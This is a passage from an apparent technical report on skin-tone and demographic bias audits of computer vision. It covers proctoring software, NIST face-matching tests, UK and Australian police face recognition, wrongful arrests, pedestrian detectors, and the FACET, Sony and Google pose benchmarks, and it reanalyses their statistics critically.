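| Exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| All flags | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Exam time under a flag | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The software also gave darker-skinned students higher "priority" scores, which tell instructors whose recording to review first.

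These figures come from real rooms and webcams, which makes them more realistic than tests on portraits. But students do look away, lean on their hands or leave the room, so a missing face isn't always the software's mistake. To account for this, the team watched the 298 recordings that were still available and found no significant differences by skin tone in movement, noise or apparent cheating. Reviewers saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of which showed a Black student. The software had given eight of those 12 its lowest priority.

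Lighting is harder to rule out. Students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or the side (p = 0.03). Yoder-Himes and colleagues argue that this can't explain the gap, partly because light direction was unrelated to flags across the whole sample. But only 41 of the 357 students were in the darker group, so a whole-sample analysis could easily miss an effect of backlighting on dark skin alone. The team also recorded the light's direction but not its brightness.

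The skin-tone labels came from the same webcams, so poor lighting could have affected them too. The gap by self-reported race was similar. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.8 minutes and White students for 0.85 minutes. Black students could still have had worse lighting, but it can't have affected the race labels.

The size of the gap in flags is less certain than its direction. Flag counts were very uneven, and one student received 57, enough to raise the average of a group of 41 by about 1.4. The team used rank-based tests, which limit the effect of extreme values on the p-values but not on the averages.

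Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with the darkest skin fared worst, much worse than men with similar skin. The evidence for that difference is weak. In the darker group, the software detected the faces of the 24 women 78% of the time and those of the 17 men 81% of the time. Many comparisons were significant for women and not for men, but with 17 men a real gap could easily fail to reach significance. To show that the skin-tone gap was larger for women, the team would have needed to compare the women's gap with the men's directly.

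### Newer detectors and test sets

Respondus may have changed its software since 2020, and face detectors in general have improved. The neural detector in the 2025 kiosk test by Cook and colleagues found every face, but detecting volunteers' faces at an airport-style kiosk is much easier than detecting those of students using laptops in badly lit bedrooms.

Gaps remain in other kinds of face classification. Cabanas and colleagues found that the true positive rate of their 2025 emotion classifier differed by up to 11 points between skin-tone groups, although that figure is uncertain because there were few dark faces.

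It is still hard to find enough dark-skinned faces in existing photo collections to repeat these audits. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes running an automatic skin-tone classifier on several popular face collections. None had a substantial share of people at Monk steps 6 to 10, not even FACET and FairFace, which were designed for fairness testing. These shares are approximate because the classifier estimated apparent tone, but an auditor who wants error rates for the darkest skin will probably have to collect new photographs.

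## Audits of face matching

Auditors have tested face matching on a much larger scale than gender labelling, mostly through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' software on millions of government photographs. The software can be hundreds of times more likely to mistake one person for another in some groups than in others. Skin tone explains less of this difference than people might conclude from the headlines.

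### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph. One-to-many matching searches a collection of stored photographs, called a gallery, for the face in one photograph. Police do this when they search custody photographs for a suspect's face.

Both tasks usually rely on the same calculation. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match. Most systems use one threshold for everybody, because the software usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture.

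A single threshold can treat groups very differently if strangers in one group look more alike to the software. Suppose pairs of strangers in group A have an average score of 20 and those in group B have 25, both on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Two photographs of the same person have an average score of 65 in either group, with a standard deviation of 8. Here is what happens at two thresholds:

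| Threshold | Strangers matched, group A | Strangers matched, group B | Same-person pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 0.09% |
| 45 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 0.62% |

At a threshold of 40, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies group B's false match rate by about 43. Raising the threshold to 45 gives group B the false match rate that group A had at 40, but the software fails to recognise about seven times as many people. The absolute gap between the two groups' false match rates shrinks, while the ratio between them grows to about 110.

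*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) includes results from ArcFace, a widely used matcher, for Caucasian, African-American and Asian people. In all three groups, pairs of different women had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men, and pairs of the same woman had lower scores than pairs of the same man. Raising the match threshold for women would therefore reduce their false matches but increase their false non-matches, which are already more common than men's.

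### An example from NIST

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, shows the false match rates of one commercial program at one threshold. The photographs were good-quality portraits from applications, and each comparison paired two different people of the same sex, from the same country and in the same age band. The program falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was about 1 in 72, or about 220 times higher. For Kenyan women aged 20 or under, it was about 1 in 200.

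The program's nominal false match rate at that threshold was 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000, so even the Polish men had a higher rate than the nominal one. The choice of pairs probably explains this. Two people picked at random are often easy to tell apart because they differ in sex, age or ancestry. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, cite a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race raised the false match rate a hundredfold. A supplier that sets its threshold using random pairs will underestimate how often the program accepts an impostor of the same age, sex and background as the real user.

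### What a larger gallery does

A one-to-many search gives the software many chances to make a mistake. If it compares the photograph with each of N people independently, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

Suppose an operator used the program above at the same threshold to search for someone who was not in a gallery of 100 people from their own group. The search would return a wrong person about 0.6% of the time for the Polish men and 75% of the time for the Nigerian women. In practice an operator would set a higher threshold for searches, but a gap between the groups would probably remain.

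The make-up of the gallery also affects how often a search returns the wrong person. In an invented example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, and men falsely match other men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then returns a wrong person about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women are only a fifth of the gallery.

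The makeup of a gallery can also distort comparisons between groups. NIST's examples of real searches include a false alarm rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times higher for West African women. But the test gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Adjusted for those numbers, the rate per comparison is about 60 times higher for East Asian women and 50 times higher for West African women, so most of the difference between the two examples comes from the gallery's makeup. This calculation assumes that nearly all false matches occur within a group, which NIST found to be broadly true.

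*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) warns that when a gallery consists largely of one demographic group, as may happen in policing, a small rise in the one-to-one rate can produce many more false matches. Some search programs avoid this by adjusting each score to the rest of the gallery. The formula above does not apply to these programs, so a buyer has to test the search itself.

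### NIST's 2019 study and its current tables

Grother and colleagues tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. The two kinds of error behaved very differently:

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratio between groups | 10 to more than 100 | Below 3 |
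| Consistency | Present in most programs | Varied more from program to program |
| Effect of better photographs | Gaps remained | Errors and gaps shrank |

With the application photographs, most programs had the highest false match rates for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. The rates for women were two to five times those for men. Several programs developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images matter. A few search programs, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups.

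Grother and colleagues used country of birth because the travel photographs had no record of race or ethnicity. They chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would roughly indicate ancestry. The United States and the United Kingdom would be poor choices. The mugshots had a recorded race, and American Indians had the highest false match rates in that set.

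NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page gives one-to-one results in tables dated March 2025. The false match rates come from comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth, with the threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. Five regions, five age bands and two sexes make 50 groups. The false non-match rates come from comparing a good portrait with a medium-quality airport photograph of the same person, at a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.00001.

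The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises these results. The most accurate program wrongly matched strangers about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and once in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten most accurate programs, this error rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

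Those ratios are somewhat uncertain. The smallest groups have few photographs, so their rates are noisy, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds more noise. Visa photographs filed under the wrong name can also look like false matches, and these errors may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation that it sees a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. The company has an interest in a low figure and gave no data, but the difference between 1.5 and 23 is too large to ignore.

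*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the latest one-to-one results had new leaders on several benchmarks and continuing differences between groups. The Federation found that some companies had sharply reduced their ratios from one version to the next, while others had made no progress or become worse. A large gap is therefore not inevitable, and buyers need to check the exact version they will use.

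### Turning 50 rates into one number

A buyer comparing dozens of programs can't easily read 50 error rates for each, so NIST also condenses them into summary measures. All of these compare groups' error rates at one threshold:

- **Worst to best:** the highest rate divided by the lowest.
- **Worst to average:** the highest rate divided by the ordinary average of all the groups' rates.
- **Worst to geometric mean:** the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of their rates multiplied together.
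- **Gini coefficient:** the average difference between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. Economists use it to measure inequality of income.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the 2024 international standard for measuring demographic differences in biometric systems, requires the Gini coefficient and the ratio of worst to geometric mean, according to NIST. It followed ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report that reviewed earlier research.

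In a 2022 draft, NIST proposed the ratio of worst to geometric mean as the leading candidate for measuring bias. A ratio of 1 means that all groups have the same error rate. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, most programs at that time scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches and from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. Corsight, an Israeli company, announced that its program had the same false match rate for Black and white men and women, but the program scored 20.63 on this measure. Both could be true, because NIST's score also compares age groups and people from other parts of the world.

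The measures can also disagree with one another. Here are invented false match rates for two programs, per million comparisons:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Program B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

The summary measures rank them differently:

| Measure | Program A | Program B | More even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 100 | 4 | B |
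| Worst to geometric mean | 3.16 | 2.83 | B |
| Worst to average | 1.33 | 2.29 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.43 | A |

Program A makes very few false matches on group 1, which raises the ratio of worst to best and lowers the geometric mean, so the program looks unfair. Program B makes four times as many false matches on group 4 as on any other group, which raises its Gini coefficient. The two measures that the ISO standard requires therefore rank the programs differently. Someone in group 4 would be better off with program A, at 100 false matches per million instead of 200, but measures of evenness don't reflect that difference.

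The geometric mean also causes problems with very accurate programs. If one group has no false matches in the test, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined. A group that by chance has only one false match can also change the ratio more than a real improvement in the worst group would.

*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reported in October that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias. The sensible response is to publish every group's rates, with the number of people behind each, and use a summary measure only to sort a long list. Buyers should choose both the measure and the boundaries between skin-tone groups before seeing the results.

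### Birthplace is not skin tone

Grother and colleagues did not try to relate the errors in NIST's tables to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone from photographs might have accuracy gaps of its own. Comparing people by birthplace does not isolate skin tone, because it varies among people born in the same country, and people from different regions also differ in many other ways, including facial structure and the cameras that took their visa photographs.

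Skin tone also doesn't explain the pattern of false matches well. East Asian people have lighter skin on average than South Asian people, but most programs in the 2019 study had more false matches among East Asians. Skin tone would also be a poor explanation for the Chinese programs' results, since the photographs were the same. More likely, software trained on few faces from a region learns fewer of the features that distinguish people there. Wu and colleagues found that dark or overexposed mugshots can add to the problem, but poor exposure doesn't seem to be the main cause.

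False non-matches depend more on the camera. In the mugshots, which police took with a standard set-up, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In the hurried border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Underexposure of dark skin could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the two collections, such as the time between a person's photographs. NIST had no skin measurements with which to test whether underexposure was the cause.

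The Department of Homeland Security's studies fill part of that gap, because its researchers measured volunteers' skin with instruments and photographed the same people with several cameras. The effect of skin tone depended on the camera in the 11-camera test that Sirotin described, and partly on the face-detection software in the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues.

NIST and Homeland Security therefore measured different problems. Homeland Security found that skin tone can affect whether a camera captures a usable face and whether the software recognises the person, and that better equipment can remove much of the effect. Its results don't explain why software so often matches strangers from West Africa or East Asia to one another in good portraits, a problem that better cameras would do little to fix.

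Many capture systems check the quality of a photograph before accepting it. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. If a quality check gives dark-skinned faces low scores, it could turn away people whom the matcher would have recognised. An audit should count those refusals as errors too.

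### Police systems in the United Kingdom

Police use face matching in three ways. Live recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective recognition searches for someone in a recorded image. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs a person and searches for a match on the spot. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has tested all three.

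The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated software from the Japanese company NEC for the Metropolitan Police in London and for South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that false alarms in live recognition rose when the match threshold fell to 0.58 and 0.56, and that Black people had significantly more of them than Asian or white people. The Metropolitan Police use 0.6. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reported that 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts at that setting in 2024–25 were correct.

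With a higher threshold, police stop fewer people by mistake. But any imbalance between groups becomes harder to detect, because ten false alarms are too few for a comparison. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising the threshold increased the ratio between the groups.

The software that officers use to search millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database had a larger problem. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this software, which comes from the German company Cognitec. At a lower threshold, searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned a wrong person 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

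A gallery with more Black faces than white ones would raise the rate for Black people. But it would need more than 100 times as many to explain the whole gap, so the software must account for most of it.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the government received the final report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about it until late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police forces had argued successfully for keeping the lower threshold because the stricter one produced fewer potential suspects. As in the threshold table,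 the lower threshold gave forces more possible leads, but Black and Asian people bore most of the extra false matches.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. It plans to use an Idemia program, which NPL has also tested, in a new national matching service. Idemia's good result in NIST's 2019 study makes the claim plausible, though NIST tested an older program. The government has also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the old software harmed anyone.

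National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a live system from Corsight using the same method and recordings as in 2023. The system recognised 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of white men, and NPL found no statistically significant effect of gender or ethnicity, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. The lack of a significant effect doesn't establish that the system works equally well for both groups. A tester would need about 217 people in each group to detect an 8-point gap reliably, by the power formula in the section on sample size. If the gap is real, Black men on a watchlist are more likely to be stopped than white men on it, which police may consider a success and some communities may consider a harm.

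Courts may face a similar problem. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) tested matchers on computer-generated faces and checked the results against real ones. On video, one matcher falsely matched Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces 2 to 2.5 times as often as the average for all groups. The study also examined likelihood ratios, which give courts a measure of how many times more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they don't. On security-camera stills, converting scores to likelihood ratios the same way for every group overstated the evidence for Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European ones. The spread between groups was 0.87 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 7.

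### The Western Australian trial

Western Australian police ran live facial recognition, also with NEC software, from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Over 100 deployments, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, and police made 122 arrests, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The police report an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the nine wrong alerts divided by all the faces scanned. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.1%. Neither figure includes the people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

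The published results have no breakdown by ethnicity or skin tone, and nine errors would be too few to draw much from anyway. Suppose a group made up 4% of the people scanned and received one of the nine false alerts. Its false alert rate would be three times everyone else's, but chance alone would give the group at least one of the nine alerts 31% of the time. If it received two, its rate would be about seven times everyone else's, and chance alone would give it at least two about 5% of the time.

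The police also cite the British and American tests as showing "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". They omit NPL's finding that an imbalance appeared at lower thresholds. The police say they use a conservative threshold but don't give its value, so outsiders can't tell which of NPL's results applies. An internal evaluation will follow.

### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect on the security video was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee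 spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

Nine cases can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police ran, how many of them were for Black suspects, or how many wrongful arrests never came to light. The cases fit the pattern of false matches in NIST's tests, but police searching for Black suspects more often could also explain them.

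Thresholds offer limited protection here because many investigators don't use them. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. The outcome depends on whoever reviews the list. Reviewers tend to make more mistakes on the same difficult pictures as the software does, and people are generally worse at telling apart faces of other races than faces of their own race.

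Rules for investigators help only if officers follow them and look for other evidence. New York's police department treats a match as a lead that doesn't justify an arrest by itself. Its software listed Trevis Williams as a possible match, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up. Officers arrested him even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

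## Audits of pedestrian detection and whole-body tracking

A car's software must first find a whole person in the camera image, who may be far away and wearing a winter coat, whereas a face matcher starts with a picture of a face. Researchers have tested pedestrian detection by skin tone since 2019. Newspapers and universities have reported a large gap, but the evidence for it has become weaker.

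### How testers score a detector

A detector draws a rectangular box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Annotators draw the correct boxes by hand. To decide whether a detection counts, the tester calculates

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the overlap is 67%. That counts as a detection under the usual 50% rule but as a miss under a stricter 75% rule.

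The miss rate is the share of people with no matching box, and recall is the share who have one. Unlike either measure, average precision also counts false boxes, such as one around a lamp post. Suppose a detector returns four boxes for a picture of three people, and from most to least confident they are right, wrong, right and right. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right. At the three correct boxes it is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is 81%. If the last box overlaps its person by only 60%, it counts as a false box under the 75% rule, and that person counts as missed. The third value becomes zero and the average precision falls to 56%.

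Average precision is hard to compare across groups because a false box can't be assigned to a skin-tone group. Suppose a detector finds everyone in a test set of 100 darker-skinned and 400 lighter-skinned people, and also draws 10 false boxes. If a tester counts all 10 against each group, precision is 100/110, or 91%, for the darker-skinned group and 400/410, or 98%, for the lighter-skinned group. The smaller group scores 7 points lower even though the detector did equally well on both.

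### Distance, clothing, darkness and occlusion

In street scenes, many things affect detection more than skin does. Small figures are harder to find, and a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away appears as tall in the picture as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. Clothing may cover everything but the face and hands, so a dark coat against a dark wall can matter more than the skin. At night, detection depends heavily on whether the person is near a street lamp. Parked cars and other pedestrians also hide parts of the body (occlusion).

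Any of these could be a confound, and they also make skin tone hard to label. Annotators can't judge the skin tone of a small, dim or half-hidden figure, so testers usually leave such people out, even though detectors are most likely to miss them.

### The 2019 study of road images

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had boxes around people but no skin tone labels. When the team tried labelling a sample of all the pedestrians, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers on different occasions. They therefore kept only people whose box covered at least 10,000 pixels, or about 160 pixels tall for a box two and a half times as tall as it is wide.

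Three online workers sorted each cropped picture from the training images into Fitzpatrick types I to III, types IV to VI, unclear, or not a person. A label counted if two workers agreed. Of 4,979 people, 3,513 received a skin-tone label, 789 of them in the darker group. Wilson and colleagues labelled the smaller validation set themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

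They then ran eight ready-made detectors, none of which had learned from BDD100K. These are the average precision scores, averaged over the eight:

| Images | Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, everyone | 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Validation, everyone | 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Validation, no occluded people | 75% | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Training, everyone | 50% | 90.7 | 93.2 |
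| Training, everyone | 75% | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Training, no occluded people | 75% | 68.6 | 65.1 |

On the validation images, the detectors found both groups about equally often but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. The gap under the 75% rule is 11.2 points, and all eight detectors showed a gap. But they were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so the eight results aren't independent. If average precision behaves roughly like a simple success rate, the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 points, and the gap is barely significant. Wilson and colleagues calculated more cautiously that the score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points.

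The validation gap was still 12.5 points after the researchers accounted for occlusion. They then tested the effect of time of day with a detector they had trained on BDD100K. In daylight, it scored 63.9 on lighter skin and 58.4 on darker skin under the 75% rule. This gap was about as large as the overall one, so darkness probably didn't cause the overall gap. At night, the detector scored 41.7 on lighter skin and 53.2 on darker skin, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people, too few to show how skin tone affects detection at night.

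The training images are also a fair test of the ready-made detectors. They include about eight times as many darker-skinned people, and the gap disappeared on them. Wilson and colleagues write in the main text that the gap persists on this larger set, but the figures in the table, which come from their appendix, show that it doesn't. A gap of 3.5 points reappeared when they removed occluded people, but that is about 1.6 standard errors, and they thought of the check only after seeing the surprising result on the training images. The larger set therefore rules out a gap of 11 points but not one of 3 or 4.

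Wilson and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by counting errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily during training. This raised the strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin, so most of the gap remained.

### The 2023 study and its correction

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four road collections, using the 50% rule. They had 3,513 skin-tone labels, the same number that online workers produced in 2019. The miss rates also fit the 2019 split of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The two studies therefore almost certainly tested detectors on the same people, so the later one isn't independent evidence.

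An early version of the paper gave these miss rates:

| Detector | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 31.1% | 38.6% |

Without two of the detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, the average gap falls from 7.5 points to 0.2. Those two missed exactly the same number of darker-skinned people, 306 of 789. This looks more like a processing fault than like two different networks failing in the same way, but that is only a guess. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), publicized the 7.5-point gap and blamed it largely on training images that contain more people with light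 skin.

The same two detectors account for the reported growth in the average gap at night, from 7.1 to 9.7 points. At night, the other six missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, by 2 points on average. The night rates imply 116 darker-skinned people, far more than the 15 in the earlier check.

In the October 2024 version of the paper, revised by Li and colleagues, the average skin-tone gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant. The three detectors with a significant gap missed lighter-skinned people more often. YOLOX and RetinaNet now miss at most 5.3% of darker-skinned people at any of three levels of image contrast. *Bias Behind the Wheel* appeared at a software engineering conference in June 2025 under its revised title, and the revised result replaces the earlier one. The King's press release still gives the old figure and has not been corrected.

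The revised result also agrees with the 2019 scores for the larger set, where detectors did slightly better on darker skin under the 50% rule. With 2,724 and 789 people in the two groups, the 95% interval around the measured gap is about ±1.7 percentage points for a detector that misses about 5% of pedestrians, and about ±4 points for one that misses half. A large gap in finding nearby pedestrians is therefore unlikely for the detectors tested, but the tests provide little evidence about distant ones. Rain raised the miss rate from about 25% to about 45% for both groups, but the rates imply only 37 darker-skinned people in the rain, too few to compare the groups.

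Li and colleagues still found an age gap in their revised paper, with detectors' miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap remained when they discarded up to four-fifths of the adults to check whether the imbalance in numbers had caused it. They attribute it to children's smaller bounding boxes.

None of these tests used a complete car. Many driverless vehicles also use radar or laser scanners, which don't depend on visible light the way cameras do. Manufacturers rarely publish how their own detectors perform.

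### FACET

Road datasets contain few people with very dark skin. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) presents a broader test set from Meta, with 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Each person fits at least one of 52 categories, mostly jobs and pastimes such as nurse, guitarist or skateboarder. Trained annotators in six countries drew the bounding boxes and recorded hair colour, hair type, lighting, visible tattoos and other attributes. Three annotators rated each person on the Monk scale, and each chose at least two neighbouring steps. One person can therefore count towards several steps, which makes the results look smoother from one step to the next than they would if the groups were separate.

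Gustafson and colleagues ran one ready-made detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, and measured recall:

| Monk step | Recall, 50% overlap | Recall, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 83.0% |
| 7 | 98.2% | 82.2% |
| 9 | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 80.4% |

Under the 50% rule, recall is flat through step 8 and then drops. The detector missed 1.6% of people at step 1 and 3.5% at step 10, about twice the rate. Merging the darkest steps with step 6 or 7 would have hidden most of this drop. Under the 75% rule, recall falls by 4.6 points across the scale. Step 10 covers more than 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

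Lighting is another possible explanation because the table combines all lighting conditions and the Monk ratings come from photographs. The hand-drawn boxes may also be less accurate around dim figures.

Hair type changed the size of the gap. Gustafson and colleagues compared people at Monk steps 1 to 3 with people at steps 8 to 10 under the 75% rule:

| Hair | Recall, lighter skin | Recall, darker skin |
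|---|---|---|
| Bald | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Dreadlocks | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Coily | 87.3% | 80.9% |
| Curly | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Wavy | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| Straight | 84.8% | 85.6% |

An audit limited to people with straight or wavy hair would have found almost no gap. The figures for dreadlocks may rest on few lighter-skinned people. The figures for bald people are more informative, because the gap also appears under the 50% rule, where the detector missed 3.3% of darker-skinned people and 1.0% of lighter-skinned people. One possible reason is that a bald dark head against a dark background lacks the outline that hair provides.

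### A benchmark with consent

Researchers at Sony AI paid people around the world to submit pictures of themselves and describe their own skin and hair, whereas Meta's annotators had to guess skin tone from existing photographs. *Nature* published the resulting paper, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, in November 2025. The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with about 3% of FACET's. Its annotations include boxes, outlines of body parts and clothing, and 33 body points per person.

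The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept about a third of them, so each usable image cost about $30. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost around $450,000 more.

The Sony team tested eight kinds of specialised model, three of which deal with the whole body by detecting people, outlining them or estimating their pose. Across all eight, people with lighter skin appeared more often in the groups with the best results, while older people and people with darker skin or African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst. The gaps were largest when the team combined skin tone with ancestry, age and pronouns, but part of the increase comes from using smaller groups, as in the skin-lesion study.

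Person detectors did better on darker skin in Sony's images but better on lighter skin in FACET. To find out why, the team modelled the detectors' errors using everything they had recorded about each image. Errors were related to whether the person was lying down or hugging someone, the shape of the image, and the number of visible body points. Among images with many visible points, Faster R-CNN showed no significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that differences in pose and occlusion explain much of the disagreement between the two datasets, but limiting the test to clear views also removes the hard images where a skin-tone gap might appear. Tests of action recognition on computer-rendered people avoid this problem by changing only the skin colour.

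Hair also affected results in the face tests. One face detector did worse on men, partly because men with no visible hair were often bald, whereas women with no visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

Participants in Sony's dataset usually stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera, so the images are more like those from a fitness app than those from a car approaching a crossing.

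### Google's body-pose figures

Google published a model card in June 2021 for its body tracker, which marks 33 points on one person for uses such as counting exercise repetitions. The test used 1,400 smartphone photographs, 100 from each of 14 world regions, and annotators judged each person's Fitzpatrick type by eye. A point counts as correct if it lies within 20% of the torso's size from the true position, which is about 10 cm for a 50 cm torso, and if the model is right about whether the point is visible. Google tested three sizes of the model:

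| Fitzpatrick type | Images (approx.) | Lite | Full | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18 | 96.3% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| II | 133 | 91.4% | 94.7% | 97.7% |
| III | 480 | 93.9% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| IV | 507 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| V | 199 | 94.5% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| VI | 63 | 96.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% |

Skin type II had the lowest score in all three models. In the lite model it scored 4.7 points below type VI, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the photographs show different people. Skin may still not be the cause. The lite model's two worst regions were Europe and Eastern Asia, where many of the people with type II skin probably came from, and photographs from those regions may have been harder for other reasons. The card doesn't break down the scores by region and skin type together. Bigger models had smaller gaps, with a range across skin types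 of 4.9 points for lite, 2.5 for full and 1.1 for heavy. A phone maker that chooses the lite model for speed therefore also gets the widest gap.

Google's own fairness test is lenient. Two people who re-annotated the photographs agreed with the original labels 97.5% of the time, and Google treats a model as unfair only if its groups differ by more than three times the remaining 2.5%, or 7.5 percentage points. The heavy model got 1.2% of body points wrong on skin type I, so it would have passed even if it had got 8.7% wrong on another type, about seven times as many.

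### Recognising people by body or gait

Google's card rules out surveillance and identity recognition. Other developers build systems for those purposes that recognise people by their build or the way they walk (their gait). These can work from behind or at distances where a face is too small to match.

No published test of a system that matches people by gait or body shape appears to report errors by skin tone or body hair. FACET and Sony's dataset can't provide those figures, because they consist of still photographs and neither was used to test this kind of matching.

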